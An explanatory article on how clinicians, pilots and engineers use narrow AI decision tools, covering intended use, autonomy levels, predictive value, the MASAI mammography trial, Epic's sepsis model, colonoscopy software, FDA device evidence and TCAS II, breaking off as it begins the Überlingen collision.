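# How clinicians, pilots and infrastructure engineers use narrow AI decision tools, and who answers for the conclusions

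## What is a narrow decision-support tool, and how does it differ from a general-purpose AI?

A narrow decision-support tool is software that performs one defined task on defined inputs and gives its result to a professional, who decides what to do. Clinicians, pilots and infrastructure engineers have used such tools for many years. In all three fields, a named person still answers for the decision, whether that is the treating physician, the pilot in command or the licensed engineer who seals the plan.

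In an eye clinic, a technician photographs the retina of a patient with diabetes, and a program reports whether the image shows diabetic retinopathy (retinal damage caused by diabetes) serious enough to send the patient to a specialist. In an airliner, a collision-avoidance system queries the transponders of nearby aircraft and estimates how soon the closest one could reach the airliner. If the time is too short, the system announces a resolution advisory, an instruction to climb, descend or hold a vertical speed. At a water utility, a model scores each length of main by how likely it is to break in the coming year, based on its age, material, surrounding soil and past breaks, and an engineer uses the scores to choose which pipes to replace.

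### The parts of a tool

The retina program accepts only one kind of photograph. It typically computes a score, such as a number between 0 and 1, and flags the image if the score is above a threshold that the maker or the clinic has set. Lowering the threshold catches more true cases but also flags more healthy people. The collision-avoidance system has the same tradeoff in its warning times, since an earlier alarm gives the crew more time to react but also goes off more often for aircraft that would have passed safely. The pipe model may have no threshold in its code. The engineer works down its ranking until the money runs out, so the budget determines the cutoff.

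A tool also has an intended use, which is the task, users, population and setting for which someone tested and approved it. The code may not enforce these limits. In a paper for a September conference of Asia-Pacific aviation authorities, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA, 2026) suggests defining the intended use by asking what task the system supports, what decision it may influence, where its operating domain ends, and what it should not be used for. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (Mukundan, Gupta and Banerjee, 2026) uses the retina case to show how narrow a use the evidence for a tool can support. A 2016 study by Gulshan and colleagues compared a program's results with ophthalmologists' judgments and found high sensitivity and specificity. Mukundan and colleagues read this as support only for detecting referable disease in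 photographs of the retina. Whether a particular clinic should refer or treat patients based on the result depends on its image quality, its patients and the clinical context missing from the photograph, and someone has to test that use in the clinic itself.

Narrow decision-support tools can use rules written by hand or learned from data. Engineers wrote the rules by hand for TCAS II, the collision-avoidance system that most airliners carry. A machine-learned tool gets its rule through training. In supervised learning, the most common method, the developer supplies examples with labels that count as correct (the "ground truth"). A cost function measures how far the model's outputs are from those labels, and an algorithm adjusts the model's parameters to reduce that difference.

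*From Tool to Agent* (Lee, Lee and Mutlu, 2026), an interview study of 16 American workers in healthcare, finance and management, counts both kinds as decision-support AI. That seems right for deciding who answers for a decision, but the two kinds differ greatly in how they can be checked. EASA observes in its 2024 concept paper on machine learning that the complexity of learned models makes them harder to verify than rule-based software. Engineers can check conventional software against written requirements. For a learned model, much of the evidence has to come from checking that the data are correct and representative, and that the model performs as well on new cases.

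### Who decides

Tools differ in how much they leave to the person using them. Some provide information, as the pipe model does when it gives a score and the engineer works out what follows from it. Others recommend an action, and a resolution advisory is an unusually forceful recommendation. Others carry out the action, as an automatic taxi system does when it steers an aircraft along the ground.

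EASA's 2024 paper mainly distinguishes systems that recommend from systems that act. At Level 1 the human takes every decision and carries out every action, so this level includes both tools that give a score and tools that suggest an action. At Level 2 the system may select and carry out actions itself, but the human keeps full oversight, can override it at any moment and remains accountable. At Level 3 the system holds the authority, and a human monitors it remotely or not at all. EASA acknowledges that this transfer of authority will need separate thought about accountability. The agency's 2026 paper adds a Level 0 for automation that gathers and analyses information without any link to a decision.

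A tool's formal level can differ from the authority it has in practice. Lee and colleagues classified systems by who held authority in practice and found that some tools that only recommended had gained authority closer to a manager's. A recruiting director described a system whose suggestion the team normally followed: "If you disagree, you have to explain yourself to the team." Radiologists in the same study also used software that only recommended, but overruling it was an ordinary part of their job. The study interviewed 16 people, too few to show how common either pattern is, and none were pilots or engineers. Still, the distinction is useful in any workplace, because a tool that recommends has gained authority when only the person who departs from it has to give reasons.

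### What a flag is worth

Four numbers describe how well a flagging tool works. *Sensitivity* is the share of true cases that it flags. *Specificity* is the share of non-cases that it leaves unflagged. The *base rate* is how common the condition or fault is among the cases the tool sees, and the *positive predictive value* is the share of flagged cases that are true cases. Makers usually advertise the first two. The professional looking at a flag needs the last one, which depends heavily on the base rate:

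positive predictive value = (sensitivity × base rate) ÷ [sensitivity × base rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − base rate)]

Take a tool with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity and run it on 1,000 people.

| | 1% are ill | 10% are ill |
|---|---|---|
| Ill people | 10 | 100 |
| Ill people flagged | 9 | 90 |
| Healthy people | 990 | 900 |
| Healthy people flagged | 99 | 90 |
| Positive predictive value | 9 of 108, or 8.3% | 90 of 180, or 50% |

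The software is identical in the two columns. At a 1% base rate, eleven of every twelve flags are false because the 10% error rate applies to so many healthy people. Raising the sensitivity to 100% would barely help, because the tool would flag 10 ill people and the same 99 healthy ones. For half the flags to be right at this base rate, with sensitivity still at 90%, the specificity would have to rise to about 99.1%.

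Whether 8.3% is good enough depends on what happens after a flag. A flagged person is about eight times as likely to be ill as a person picked at random, which easily justifies a second look at a photograph. The same figure may not justify digging up a road to inspect a main. The example also makes the tool look better than it would in practice, because it holds sensitivity and specificity fixed while the base rate changes. Both tend to change too, because ill people in a specialist's clinic usually have more advanced disease, which is easier to spot, than those found by a screening programme.

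### General-purpose AI

A general-purpose AI accepts open-ended requests across many tasks. Familiar examples are large language models such as GPT, Gemini and Claude, which developers train on very large amounts of text to produce text in reply. A physician can ask one about a drug interaction and then have it draft a letter to an insurer. Since 2020, American federal law has defined AI as a machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for "a given set of human-defined objectives". That definition fits the retina program well, but KFF's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and Health Policy* (2026) calls it outdated in some ways because it does not fully cover systems that generate content.

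Making the table above required a list of cases with a right answer for each. No such list exists for everything a physician might type into a general-purpose AI. Testers can draw up a sample of questions, but the resulting figure describes only that sample. In a comparison that Krithik Vishwanath's group published in *Nature Medicine* in 2026, Gemini scored 97.4% on questions from the US medical licensing examination and 79.3% on open-ended medical conversations, according to EMARKETER's *GPT, Gemini, and Claude surpass medical AI tools in physician tests*. Neither score gives Gemini's overall error rate in medicine, and a cardiologist could infer little from either about its accuracy on anticoagulant questions.

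Prose answers are also harder to evaluate than flags. A flag can be checked against the eventual diagnosis, but a prose answer can be mostly correct and still give a wrong dose and omit an exception. Feng, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries*, had practising physicians compare pairs of such answers on accuracy, clinical utility, source quality, verifiability and completeness. When two physicians judged the same pair, their ratings fell within one step of each other on a five-point scale about three quarters of the time. Agreement beyond chance, measured by weighted kappa (where 1 is perfect), ranged from 0.23 to 0.38 on four of the criteria and was 0.09 on verifiability. Feng and colleagues call the higher values moderate to high, but they are only fair by a widely used convention. If matched specialists differ this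 much about which answer is better, a single accuracy figure for prose leaves out a good deal.

General models also differ in that their performance depends strongly on the instructions that accompany the question, as Feng and colleagues warn. The retina program has no input for a question, so users cannot phrase one badly. Feng and colleagues also fixed the general models' settings to remove random variation between runs, which a physician using an ordinary chat window generally cannot do.

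Narrow tools and general models also differ in who has tested them for a given use. The maker of a narrow tool chose its use and had to produce evidence for it. The maker of a general model will have run many tests, but probably none on, say, adjusting antibiotic doses in one hospital's kidney patients. Mukundan and colleagues hold that an institution must show validity for the particular claim and use, and they apply this to summaries, diagnoses and patient conversations from language models just as they do to the retina program. On that view, a hospital using a general model has to do work that the maker of a narrow tool would already have done, at least in part.

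### Tools in between

Some of the most popular clinical software fits neither description well. OpenEvidence answers physicians' typed questions by searching journals and treatment guidelines and summarising what it finds, with links to the studies. Roughly half of US physicians use it, according to surveys reported by KFF. The company's own figure is nearly 65%, according to Mint's *OpenEvidence becomes go-to AI assistant for nearly 65% of US doctors*, which relays NBC News reporting.

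OpenEvidence restricts its users, who must verify their professional credentials, and its sources, but not the tasks it is used for. Physicians also use it to write discharge notes and prepare for licensing examinations, as Mint reports. Harvard Medical School's *First Large-Scale Study Shows How Doctors Use AI in Medicine* summarises a *JAMA* study of about 950,000 clinicians, which classed only 51.9% of queries as clinical decision-making. About 70% of surgeons' queries concerned non-surgical topics, according to TechTarget's *AI-based clinical intelligence is all the rage. But who is using it?* By the definitions above, OpenEvidence is closer to a general-purpose AI with restricted sources than to the retina program, even though it serves a single profession.

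The evidence conflicts on whether the restriction makes the answers better. In *Answering real-world clinical questions using large language model based systems* (2024), reviewers judged that OpenEvidence gave relevant, evidence-based answers to 24% of questions, against 2% to 10% for off-the-shelf models, though the reviewers knew which system had produced each answer. By December 2025, Vishwanath, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) had found, in *Generalist Large Language Models Outperform Clinical Tools on Medical Benchmarks*, that newer general models scored higher than both OpenEvidence and a rival, UpToDate Expert AI. Their *Nature Medicine* paper found the same with still newer models. On the open-ended conversations, GPT scored 88.0% and OpenEvidence 62.6%. One referee, whose report on the first version appears in the journal's *Peer Review File* (2026), thought the design and the claims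 were fundamentally flawed but accepted that the basic observation might be right.

Feng and colleagues found the reverse. Their 149 physicians, who did not know which system had produced each answer, preferred OpenEvidence to GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8 on all five criteria. On accuracy, its wins exceeded its losses by 24.7 percentage points. But the questions came from OpenEvidence's own users, the company ran the survey, and only 1.2% of the physicians it contacted completed the evaluation. Feng and colleagues point out that a study favouring the general models used questions from an enterprise version of ChatGPT. So each kind of system did best on questions that physicians had chosen to ask it. That may be bias, or physicians may be taking each question to the kind of system that suits it. When Feng and colleagues tested the systems on HealthBench, a question set from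 neither source, OpenEvidence still led, but by a smaller margin of 14.1 points.

A developer can also turn a general model into something close to a narrow tool by putting it behind a fixed form, so that it only drafts the record of a clinic visit, or only returns "refer" or "do not refer" for a letter from a family doctor. The referral tool's sensitivity and specificity can be measured like those of any other flagging tool, but the results apply only to the version of the underlying model that was tested. Feng and colleagues could identify the version of OpenEvidence they tested only by its date, 15 June 2026, because the service had no version number.

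### Testable and brittle, flexible and unproven

The main argument for narrow tools is that someone can establish how often they are wrong for a stated use, but that error rate may not hold when the tool is used elsewhere. A model trained on X-rays from several hospitals can learn features specific to each hospital, and if pneumonia is more common at one of them, the model will score well by recognising the hospital rather than the disease. Mukundan and colleagues note that the usual test, which randomly divides one dataset into training and test samples, can leave the same artefact in both. The user gets no warning, since the output looks the same whether or not the case resembles the training data. One radiologist in Lee and colleagues' study wanted to be told when a scan did not match the training data, or when slice thickness or angle might limit the software's performance.

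A general model is not limited to one task in this way. It will answer a question about a rare disease for which no company would ever build a detector, and it can take account of a patient's history that the retina program has no field for. This is an advantage when the alternative is no help at all, but good performance on one question is weak evidence of good performance on the next. A hospital could test a general model on one use at a time, but doing so is expensive. Feng and colleagues' evaluation required emailing 12,000 physicians and collecting 1,156 paired comparisons. It covered a single week's questions from one platform and was still too small to estimate performance within any one specialty. Feng and colleagues also identify the expense of collecting new expert ratings after each model update as a barrier, and a hospital with ten uses in mind would need ten such tests.

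## How do clinicians use these tools, and do patients benefit?

A hospital that buys a narrow tool can usually get an error rate for it, but the error rate doesn't measure whether patients will be better off. A tool can find more disease, save clinicians time or leave patients healthier, and it can do any one of these without the others. If software finds a cancer two years early but treatment would have worked equally well later, the patient gains only an earlier diagnosis. If the cancer would never have caused symptoms, finding it is called overdiagnosis, and any operation to remove it is unnecessary. Software that lets one radiologist do the reading work of two saves time even if it never finds an extra cancer.

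Most studies measure only detection, because researchers can do so quickly. Few people in a screening programme die of the disease in any one year, so a trial that measures deaths has to follow a very large number of people for years. Researchers have studied machine-learned tools closely in breast screening, sepsis care and colonoscopy, and their findings differ.

### Breast screening

Sweden invites women for a mammogram every 18 months to two years, or every year if their risk is higher, according to The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening*. Two radiologists normally read each examination, which catches more cancers than a single reading but takes a lot of their time. Germany's programme also requires two readers. According to *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, its radiologists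 read hundreds of images a week, most with no sign of cancer, and screening programmes are short of radiologists.

The MASAI trial (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence) tested whether software could pick out the mammograms that need a second reader. Between April 2021 and December 2022, a team led from Lund University randomly assigned more than 105,000 women at four sites in south-west Sweden to AI-supported reading or ordinary double reading.

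In the AI group, a program called Transpara gave the images from each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. Examinations that scored 1 to 9 went to one radiologist, and those that scored 10 went to two. The program also marked suspicious areas on the images if the score was 8 or higher. Radiologists saw the score and any marks, read the mammogram and decided whether to call the woman back for more tests, so the software never cleared anyone by itself.

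*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, reports that among the first 80,033 women in the trial, radiologists using the software found 6.1 cancers per 1,000, against 5.1 with double reading. The difference narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.052). Radiologists called back slightly more women with the software (2.2% against 2.0%), and 1.5% of women in each group had a false alarm. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, written by an expert panel, reports that in the whole trial radiologists found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 with the software, against 5.0 with double reading. The number of readings fell by 44%, from two per examination to a little over one. The saving in hours could be smaller if radiologists spend longer on examinations that come with marks to check.

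The trial's main outcome was the number of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear mammogram and either before the next screening round or within two years of the mammogram. Radiologists missed some of these cancers, and others grew quickly. As a group, they tend to be more dangerous than cancers found at screening. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) published the results in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading*. The table shows these results beside the detection rates.

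| | With the software | Double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Invasive interval cancers | 75 | 89 |
| Interval cancers at stage T2 or above (mostly over 2 cm) | 38 | 48 |

Gommers and colleagues designed the trial to show that the software made interval cancers at most 20% more common, a weaker claim than that it made them rarer. The rate was 12% lower with the software, but the 95% confidence interval for the ratio ran from 0.65 to 1.18, so the true effect could be anything from a fall of about a third to a rise of nearly a fifth, just within the 20% limit. Live Science's *'A second set of eyes'* presented the trial as the first proof that AI improves outcomes for patients with breast cancer, but these results don't prove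 that. They do show that a programme can drop most second readings, find more cancers at screening and be fairly confident that interval cancers won't increase much.

The rise in sensitivity was statistically significant (p = 0.031), but it is easy to overinterpret. Screening trials count true cases as the cancers found at screening plus the interval cancers, so sensitivity with the software is 6.4 ÷ (6.4 + 1.55), or 80.5%. The software raised cancers found at screening by 1.4 per 1,000 and lowered interval cancers by only 0.2. If all the extra cancers had been about to cause symptoms, interval cancers would have fallen by about as much as detections rose. On these averages, roughly six in seven of the extra cancers would have stayed undetected until at least the next round. Some of those would have grown and become harder to treat, which is what screening aims to prevent, but others might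 never have caused harm.

The European panel is hopeful because most of the extra cancers were small, invasive and had not reached the lymph nodes. Gommers and colleagues add some support, finding that sensitivity rose for invasive cancers but not for in-situ ones (cancers still confined to the duct or lobule where they began), which are the kind doctors most suspect of being overdiagnosed. The AI group also had fewer large interval cancers, though the counts are small and the researchers report them only descriptively. The next screening round should provide more evidence. If the software only brought diagnoses forward, radiologists should find fewer cancers in the AI group next time, but if the AI group's total stays higher for many years, overdiagnosis becomes the more likely explanation.

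The MASAI trial found better detection with less reading. Better health is plausible but not yet shown, because the trial has not reported deaths. It also tested only one product in one part of Sweden. The gain in detection is probably not limited to Sweden, though, since the European panel cites two non-randomised studies in which detection rose by 17% and 18%.

### Sepsis alerts

Many American hospitals use software to watch for sepsis, in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs, because early treatment saves lives. No test can settle whether a patient has sepsis the way a biopsy can settle whether a mark on a mammogram is cancer. Sokol, Fackler and Vogt (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence Should Genuinely Support Clinical Reasoning and Decision Making*, note that clinicians still lack the laboratory tests, biological markers and imaging features that would identify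 it.

The best-known example is the Epic Sepsis Model, which runs inside the electronic health record that Epic Systems sells to hospitals. Every 15 minutes it uses measurements and other entries from a patient's record to compute a risk score from 0 to 100. When the score passes the hospital's threshold, the system alerts a clinician, who may then examine the patient, order blood cultures, start antibiotics or decide that nothing is wrong. Epic released the first version in 2018. It was a logistic regression, essentially a weighted sum of the inputs, which Epic developed and validated on data from 405,000 patient encounters. It was therefore machine-learned, though much simpler than Transpara.

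In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) tested Epic's sepsis model, which hundreds of hospitals already used, on 38,455 past hospitalisations at the University of Michigan's medical centre. Patients developed sepsis in 2,552 of these, about 7%. The main measure was the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis gets a higher score than a randomly chosen patient who does not. A coin flip gives 0.5 and a perfect model gives 1. Epic had reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83, but the Michigan team found 0.63.

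At a threshold of 6, the model raised alerts in 6,971 hospitalisations (18% of the total) but missed 1,709 of the 2,552 cases of sepsis, giving it a sensitivity of 33%. Only 843 of the hospitalisations with alerts involved sepsis, a positive predictive value of 12%. Staff would therefore have had to evaluate eight patients to find one with sepsis, even if they answered only the first alert for each patient. For many of the patients with sepsis whom the model flagged, the alert added little because clinicians had already started treatment. The model identified only 183 patients, 7% of those with sepsis, who had not received antibiotics in time.

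In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Karandeep Singh, who worked on the study, gave two reasons for the gap. Epic had identified cases from hospital bills, and hospitals do not bill for sepsis consistently. It had also dated the start of sepsis from when a clinician acted, for example by ordering antibiotics. Such a test counts the model as having spotted sepsis that staff had already spotted, an example of a wider problem with labels created by professionals' own actions. The model's first version also used antibiotic orders as an input, which may have made this problem worse. The Michigan team excluded scores that came after a clinician had intervened. Singh thought the two sides disagreed about what sepsis is and when it starts, and did not accuse Epic of a faulty calculation.

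According to Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, Epic replied that a higher threshold, which gives fewer false positives, would suit attending physicians and nurses. But the model would then miss more than the 67% of cases it already missed. The AUC measures performance across all thresholds, so changing the threshold could not have raised the model's AUC of 0.63.

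The Epic sepsis model has also performed poorly outside Michigan. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support Tools* gives a pooled AUC of 0.65 for the first version, with very large differences between sites. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports single estimates from 0.47, slightly worse than chance, to 0.83. The model did worse in hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several illnesses, according to the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*, though these are hospitals where a good warning would be very valuable.

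Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022. It uses gradient-boosted trees, a long series of small decision trees that each correct the errors of those before them, and each hospital can tune it on its own past patients. By August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals used it, by Epic's count, and more than 100 organisations still ran the original. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested Epic's updated model on 227,091 patient encounters at four American health systems, using scores it had produced in live service. The new version beat the old one at every site and threshold. To compare the sites, they set each one's threshold so that the model caught 60% of the septic patients it could score.

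| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encounters with sepsis | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| AUC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Threshold score | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Specificity | 83% | 88% | 94% | 96% |
| Positive predictive value | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Septic patients left out of the test | 30.1% | 15.4% | 9.8% | 20.0% |

A score of 14 at Michigan corresponded to a score of 37 at Emory, so a hospital that copied another's threshold could miss far more sepsis than it expected. The share of alerts that are correct also depends on how common sepsis is. MetroHealth had the best AUC and specificity, yet a smaller share of its alerts were correct than in Oregon, where sepsis was more than three times as common.

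The last row of the table covers patients who met the criteria for sepsis in their first hour, before they had a complete blood count. Epic advises against relying on the model's scores before that test, so Wong and colleagues left these patients out. These patients made up 30.1% of all septic patients at Michigan. If they are counted as missed, the model caught about 42% of Michigan's sepsis at that threshold.

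Busy staff also deal with alerts one at a time, over hours. They would have had to handle or silence 21 to 35 alerts for each case of sepsis that began within the next 12 hours. Silencing repeats for eight hours cut the number of alerts sharply, but most of the remaining ones were false.

The new version does give useful warning in the cases it catches. It crossed the threshold a median of 1.4 to 7.1 hours, depending on the site, before clinicians first showed they suspected sepsis by ordering antibiotics, a lactate test or cultures. But the study counted a case as sepsis only if clinicians had ordered cultures and antibiotics. A patient whom nobody treated therefore could not count as a missed case, and an alert that prompted those orders could help a patient meet the definition, making the alert appear correct. Wong and colleagues doubt that this distorted the results much, because sepsis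 rates stayed level after the switch and the old model had already been sending alerts at all four sites.

The 2026 team acknowledges that it did not study whether the model saves lives. It cites a randomised project, published in 2022 by team member Yasir Tarabichi, on how quickly emergency department patients received antibiotics after a sepsis warning. Antibiotic timing is a closer measure of patients' health than AUC, but it is still an indirect one. So far, the evidence for Epic's second version shows better detection than before but no measured gain in health. The alerts are more likely to take up staff time than to save it.

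Sokol and colleagues give a reason why even an accurate model might not help much. Many clinical models score a patient using readings from a single moment. If two patients have the same readings at noon, such a model will give them the same score, even if one is getting worse and the other is recovering and nearly ready to go home. A doctor who has seen both since the morning knows which one is recovering.

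### Polyps in colonoscopy

During a colonoscopy, an endoscopist passes a camera through the bowel to look for polyps, which are growths on its lining. Some polyps, called adenomas, can turn into cancer over many years, so the endoscopist removes them on the spot. Detection software receives the live video and draws a box on the monitor around any part of the picture that resembles a polyp. The endoscopist looks again, decides whether it is a polyp, and removes it or moves on. A pathologist can later examine the removed tissue. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised one of these tools, GI Genius, in April 2021, according to FDA's *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning (AI/ML)-Enabled Medical Devices* (2023).

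*Augmentation or erosion?* names colonoscopy and breast screening as the image-reading tasks with the strongest evidence of benefit, because both have been tested in randomised trials. The colonoscopy trials usually measure the adenoma detection rate, the share of patients in whom the endoscopist finds at least one adenoma. In an Italian trial of GI Genius that Alessandro Repici and colleagues published in 2020, the rate was about 55% with the software and 40% without it. Cesare Hassan and colleagues pooled 21 randomised trials in 2023 and found rates of 44% with software and 36% without.

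The software clearly helps endoscopists find more adenomas, but most of the extra ones are very small. Hassan and colleagues found no increase in advanced adenomas, the larger or more abnormal ones that are most likely to become cancer, and later pooled analyses found at most a small increase. Endoscopists using the software also removed more polyps that turned out not to be adenomas, and their examinations took slightly longer.

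The case for finding more small polyps rests largely on a 2014 study by Douglas Corley and colleagues, who compared gastroenterologists with high and low detection rates in a Californian health system. For each extra percentage point in a doctor's detection rate, patients had about a 3% lower risk of later colorectal cancer. If finding adenomas with software lowers the risk by the same amount, a gain of eight points would prevent roughly a fifth of those later cancers.

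Experts disagree about whether finding more polyps with software prevents cancer. Patients of doctors with high detection rates get less cancer, but those doctors may also withdraw the camera more slowly, insist on a cleaner bowel and remove each polyp more completely, and any of these could explain the difference. The software only marks suspected polyps on the screen. Few polyps under about five millimetres ever become cancer. Removing them carries a small risk of bleeding, adds pathology bills and, for some patients, leads to an earlier repeat colonoscopy that takes a slot someone else may need more. An expert panel writing in the *BMJ* in 2025 weighed this up and made a weak recommendation against routine use of the software. The American Gastroenterological Association declined that year to recommend for or against it.

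The trials so far show better detection, mostly of small growths, but they have not established whether patients' health improves. A trial that counted cancers instead of polyps could answer that question, but it would have to follow many thousands of people for perhaps a decade, and by then the software would have changed several times. If endoscopists who come to depend on the software lose skill, that would reduce any benefit to patients.

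### How many tools have trials like these

The FDA's public list of authorised medical devices that use AI had 1,614 entries after its update of 4 September 2026, according to IntuitionLabs' *FDA-Approved AI Medical Devices List* (2026). Mesko's *The Current State Of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) also puts the total at over 1,600. About three quarters are in radiology. Pouyan Golshani, a radiologist who analysed the list, suggests in GigHz's *Three in Four FDA Authorizations of AI Medical Devices Were in Radiology* (2026) that this is because radiology already had digital images, common file standards and systems for sending scans to whoever reads them. The list leaves out AI that hospitals use but that falls outside device regulation, and the FDA does not claim that it is complete.

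Very few of the listed devices have been tested in a randomised trial. Lunde (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, searched trial registers and journals for every device authorised by 5 December 2025. He could link only 34 of the 1,357 (2.5%) to a registered prospective trial, which enrols patients and follows them over time. Twelve had a peer-reviewed publication, and three had evidence on outcomes that patients would notice, such as death, illness or readmission to hospital.

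A prospective trial need not be randomised, so 34 is too high a count of randomised trials. Lunde classes 62% of the studies as observational, meaning that the researchers did not assign patients to different kinds of care. If that 62% is a share of the 34 trials, at most 13 devices, or about 1% of the list, had a randomised trial. TechTarget's *Less than 1% of FDA-cleared AI devices tested for clinical benefits* reports that companies led 32 of the 34 trials and that most of the trials concentrated on accuracy.

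The route to market explains much of this. Of the 903 devices on the list in August 2024, 877 had come through the 510(k) process (RAPS, 2025). In that process, the maker has to show that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale, which it can often do without a new trial on patients.

There are probably somewhat more randomised trials than Lunde's figures imply, because he relied partly on trial registrations linked in FDA summaries. Those summaries are written at the time of authorisation, so they leave out trials that academics start years later. Even if he missed as many randomised trials as he found, the share would be only about 2%.

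## How do pilots use tools that tell them what to do?

A radiologist who sees a high Transpara score still reads the mammogram, and an endoscopist looks again at any area the software has boxed. Airline pilots, by contrast, learn to follow TCAS II without checking its advice first. When it issues a resolution advisory, the pilot flying switches off the autopilot and begins the manoeuvre within five seconds, usually before anyone in the cockpit could work out whether the advice is right. American airlines have flown with this rule-based system since 1990. Since then, at least one crew has done the opposite of what it advised, with terrible results.

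### From interrogation to command

About once a second, TCAS II sends a radio query to the transponders of nearby aircraft, the same devices that answer air traffic control's radar. It works out each aircraft's distance from the delay before the reply and its bearing from a directional antenna. The reply usually includes the aircraft's altitude. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) warns in its 2011 introduction to the system that TCAS II offers no protection against an aircraft without a working transponder.

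Successive replies show how fast the distance is shrinking. Dividing the distance by the closing speed gives tau, the time left until the closest approach. Two aircraft 8 nautical miles apart and closing at 960 knots have 8 ÷ 960 of an hour, or 30 seconds. Time is a better trigger than distance because 8 miles is a comfortable gap between two aircraft flying the same way at similar speeds but an emergency between two meeting head-on.

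The thresholds grow with altitude, since aircraft fly faster higher up. These are some of the values the FAA gives:

| Aircraft's altitude | Traffic advisory | Resolution advisory |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 to 2,350 feet above ground | 25 seconds | 15 seconds |
| 5,000 to 10,000 feet | 40 seconds | 25 seconds |
| 10,000 to 20,000 feet | 45 seconds | 30 seconds |
| 20,000 to 42,000 feet | 48 seconds | 35 seconds |

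At cruising altitude, the two aircraft closing at 960 knots would have set off the first alert at 12.8 miles and the second at 9.3 miles. The system gives no resolution advisories below about 1,000 feet.

Time alone is a poor guide when aircraft close slowly. Two aircraft a mile apart and closing at 20 knots have three minutes left by this arithmetic, but a small turn by either could eliminate most of that time. TCAS II therefore also uses a fixed distance for each alert, 1.1 miles for a resolution advisory at cruising altitude. A second, vertical test uses the time until the two aircraft reach the same altitude, or their vertical separation if that is already small. An alert sounds only if both the horizontal and vertical tests are met.

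The first alert is the traffic advisory. A voice says "traffic, traffic", and the other aircraft turns into a yellow circle on the display. The crew look for it and get ready, but they do not manoeuvre. If the time to the closest point keeps falling, the software projects the other aircraft's path to that point and compares two paths for its own aircraft, one climbing and one descending. It normally picks the direction that gives more vertical separation, but it avoids crossing the other aircraft's altitude if staying on the same side gives enough room, which is 300 to 700 feet depending on altitude. It then chooses the gentlest manoeuvre that gives enough separation, and the voice says, for example, "climb, climb".

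If the other aircraft also has TCAS II, the two systems exchange messages so that one crew is told to climb and the other to descend. The first system to choose a direction sends its choice to the other, which must then choose the opposite. If both choose the same direction at once, the system with the higher transponder address reverses its choice. The advisory can strengthen, weaken or reverse as the encounter develops, and it ends with the announcement "clear of conflict".

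According to the FAA, safety studies found that TCAS II would reduce near mid-air collisions by more than 90 percent, but would also cause a few that would not otherwise have happened. Its protection depends on pilots responding as its designers assumed.

### Why pilots don't stop to check

Suppose an aircraft is flying level at cruising altitude when a climb advisory sounds 35 seconds before the closest approach. If the pilot reacts in five seconds and pulls up at the rate the designers assumed, into a climb of 1,500 feet per minute, the aircraft gains about 700 feet before the two pass. If the crew spend another ten seconds discussing the advisory, it gains only about 460 feet, less than the 600 feet the system is designed to achieve at that altitude.

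The crew would also have little information to judge by. A radiologist can check a mark against the mammogram, which contains everything the software used, and can consult the patient's history. Pilots have a small display and a view that may be dark or full of cloud, and they can't see what advisory the other crew has received. A crew that improvises may fly into the path the other aircraft has been told to take.

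Following an unnecessary resolution advisory usually disrupts a flight very little, because the aircraft moves only 300 to 500 feet from its assigned altitude and the crew then return to it. According to FAA slides for a 2024 aviation meeting, an advisory does not necessarily mean that a near collision was coming, or even that the aircraft had broken the separation rules. The positive predictive value could therefore be quite low, if a "true case" means a collision that would really have happened. By contrast, a false positive in breast screening means a recall, perhaps a biopsy and weeks of worry. A radiologist can spend another minute on the image without harming the woman, so the second look is worth having.

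Too many needless advisories can make pilots distrust a system. In the late 1960s and early 1970s, several manufacturers built collision-avoidance systems that worked in staged tests, but the regulator and the airlines concluded that the systems would raise so many unnecessary alarms around busy airports that crews would stop believing them. Hospital staff who get dozens of sepsis alerts for each real case have much the same problem.

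American guidance allows a crew to deviate from an advisory if following it would endanger the flight, or if they have definitely seen the aircraft that caused it and can keep clear of it. Even then, they must not manoeuvre in the direction opposite to the advisory. The FAA adds that a crew that does not respond "effectively takes responsibility for achieving safe separation". The pilot in command keeps final authority, but has to use it within a few seconds and with less information than the computers have exchanged.

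### The collision at Überlingen

On the night of 1 July 2002, two aircraft approached each other at right angles at 36,000 feet near Überlingen, Germany. One was a Russian Tupolev Tu-154M flying from Moscow to Barcelona with 60 passengers and nine crew, and the other was a Boeing 757 cargo aircraft flying from Bergamo to Brussels with two pilots. Both aircraft had the same version of TCAS II, and both systems worked. Germany's air accident investigation agency, the BFU, reconstructed the last minutes from the flight recorders, radar data and the memory of the Tupolev's TCAS computer (*Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02*, 2004).

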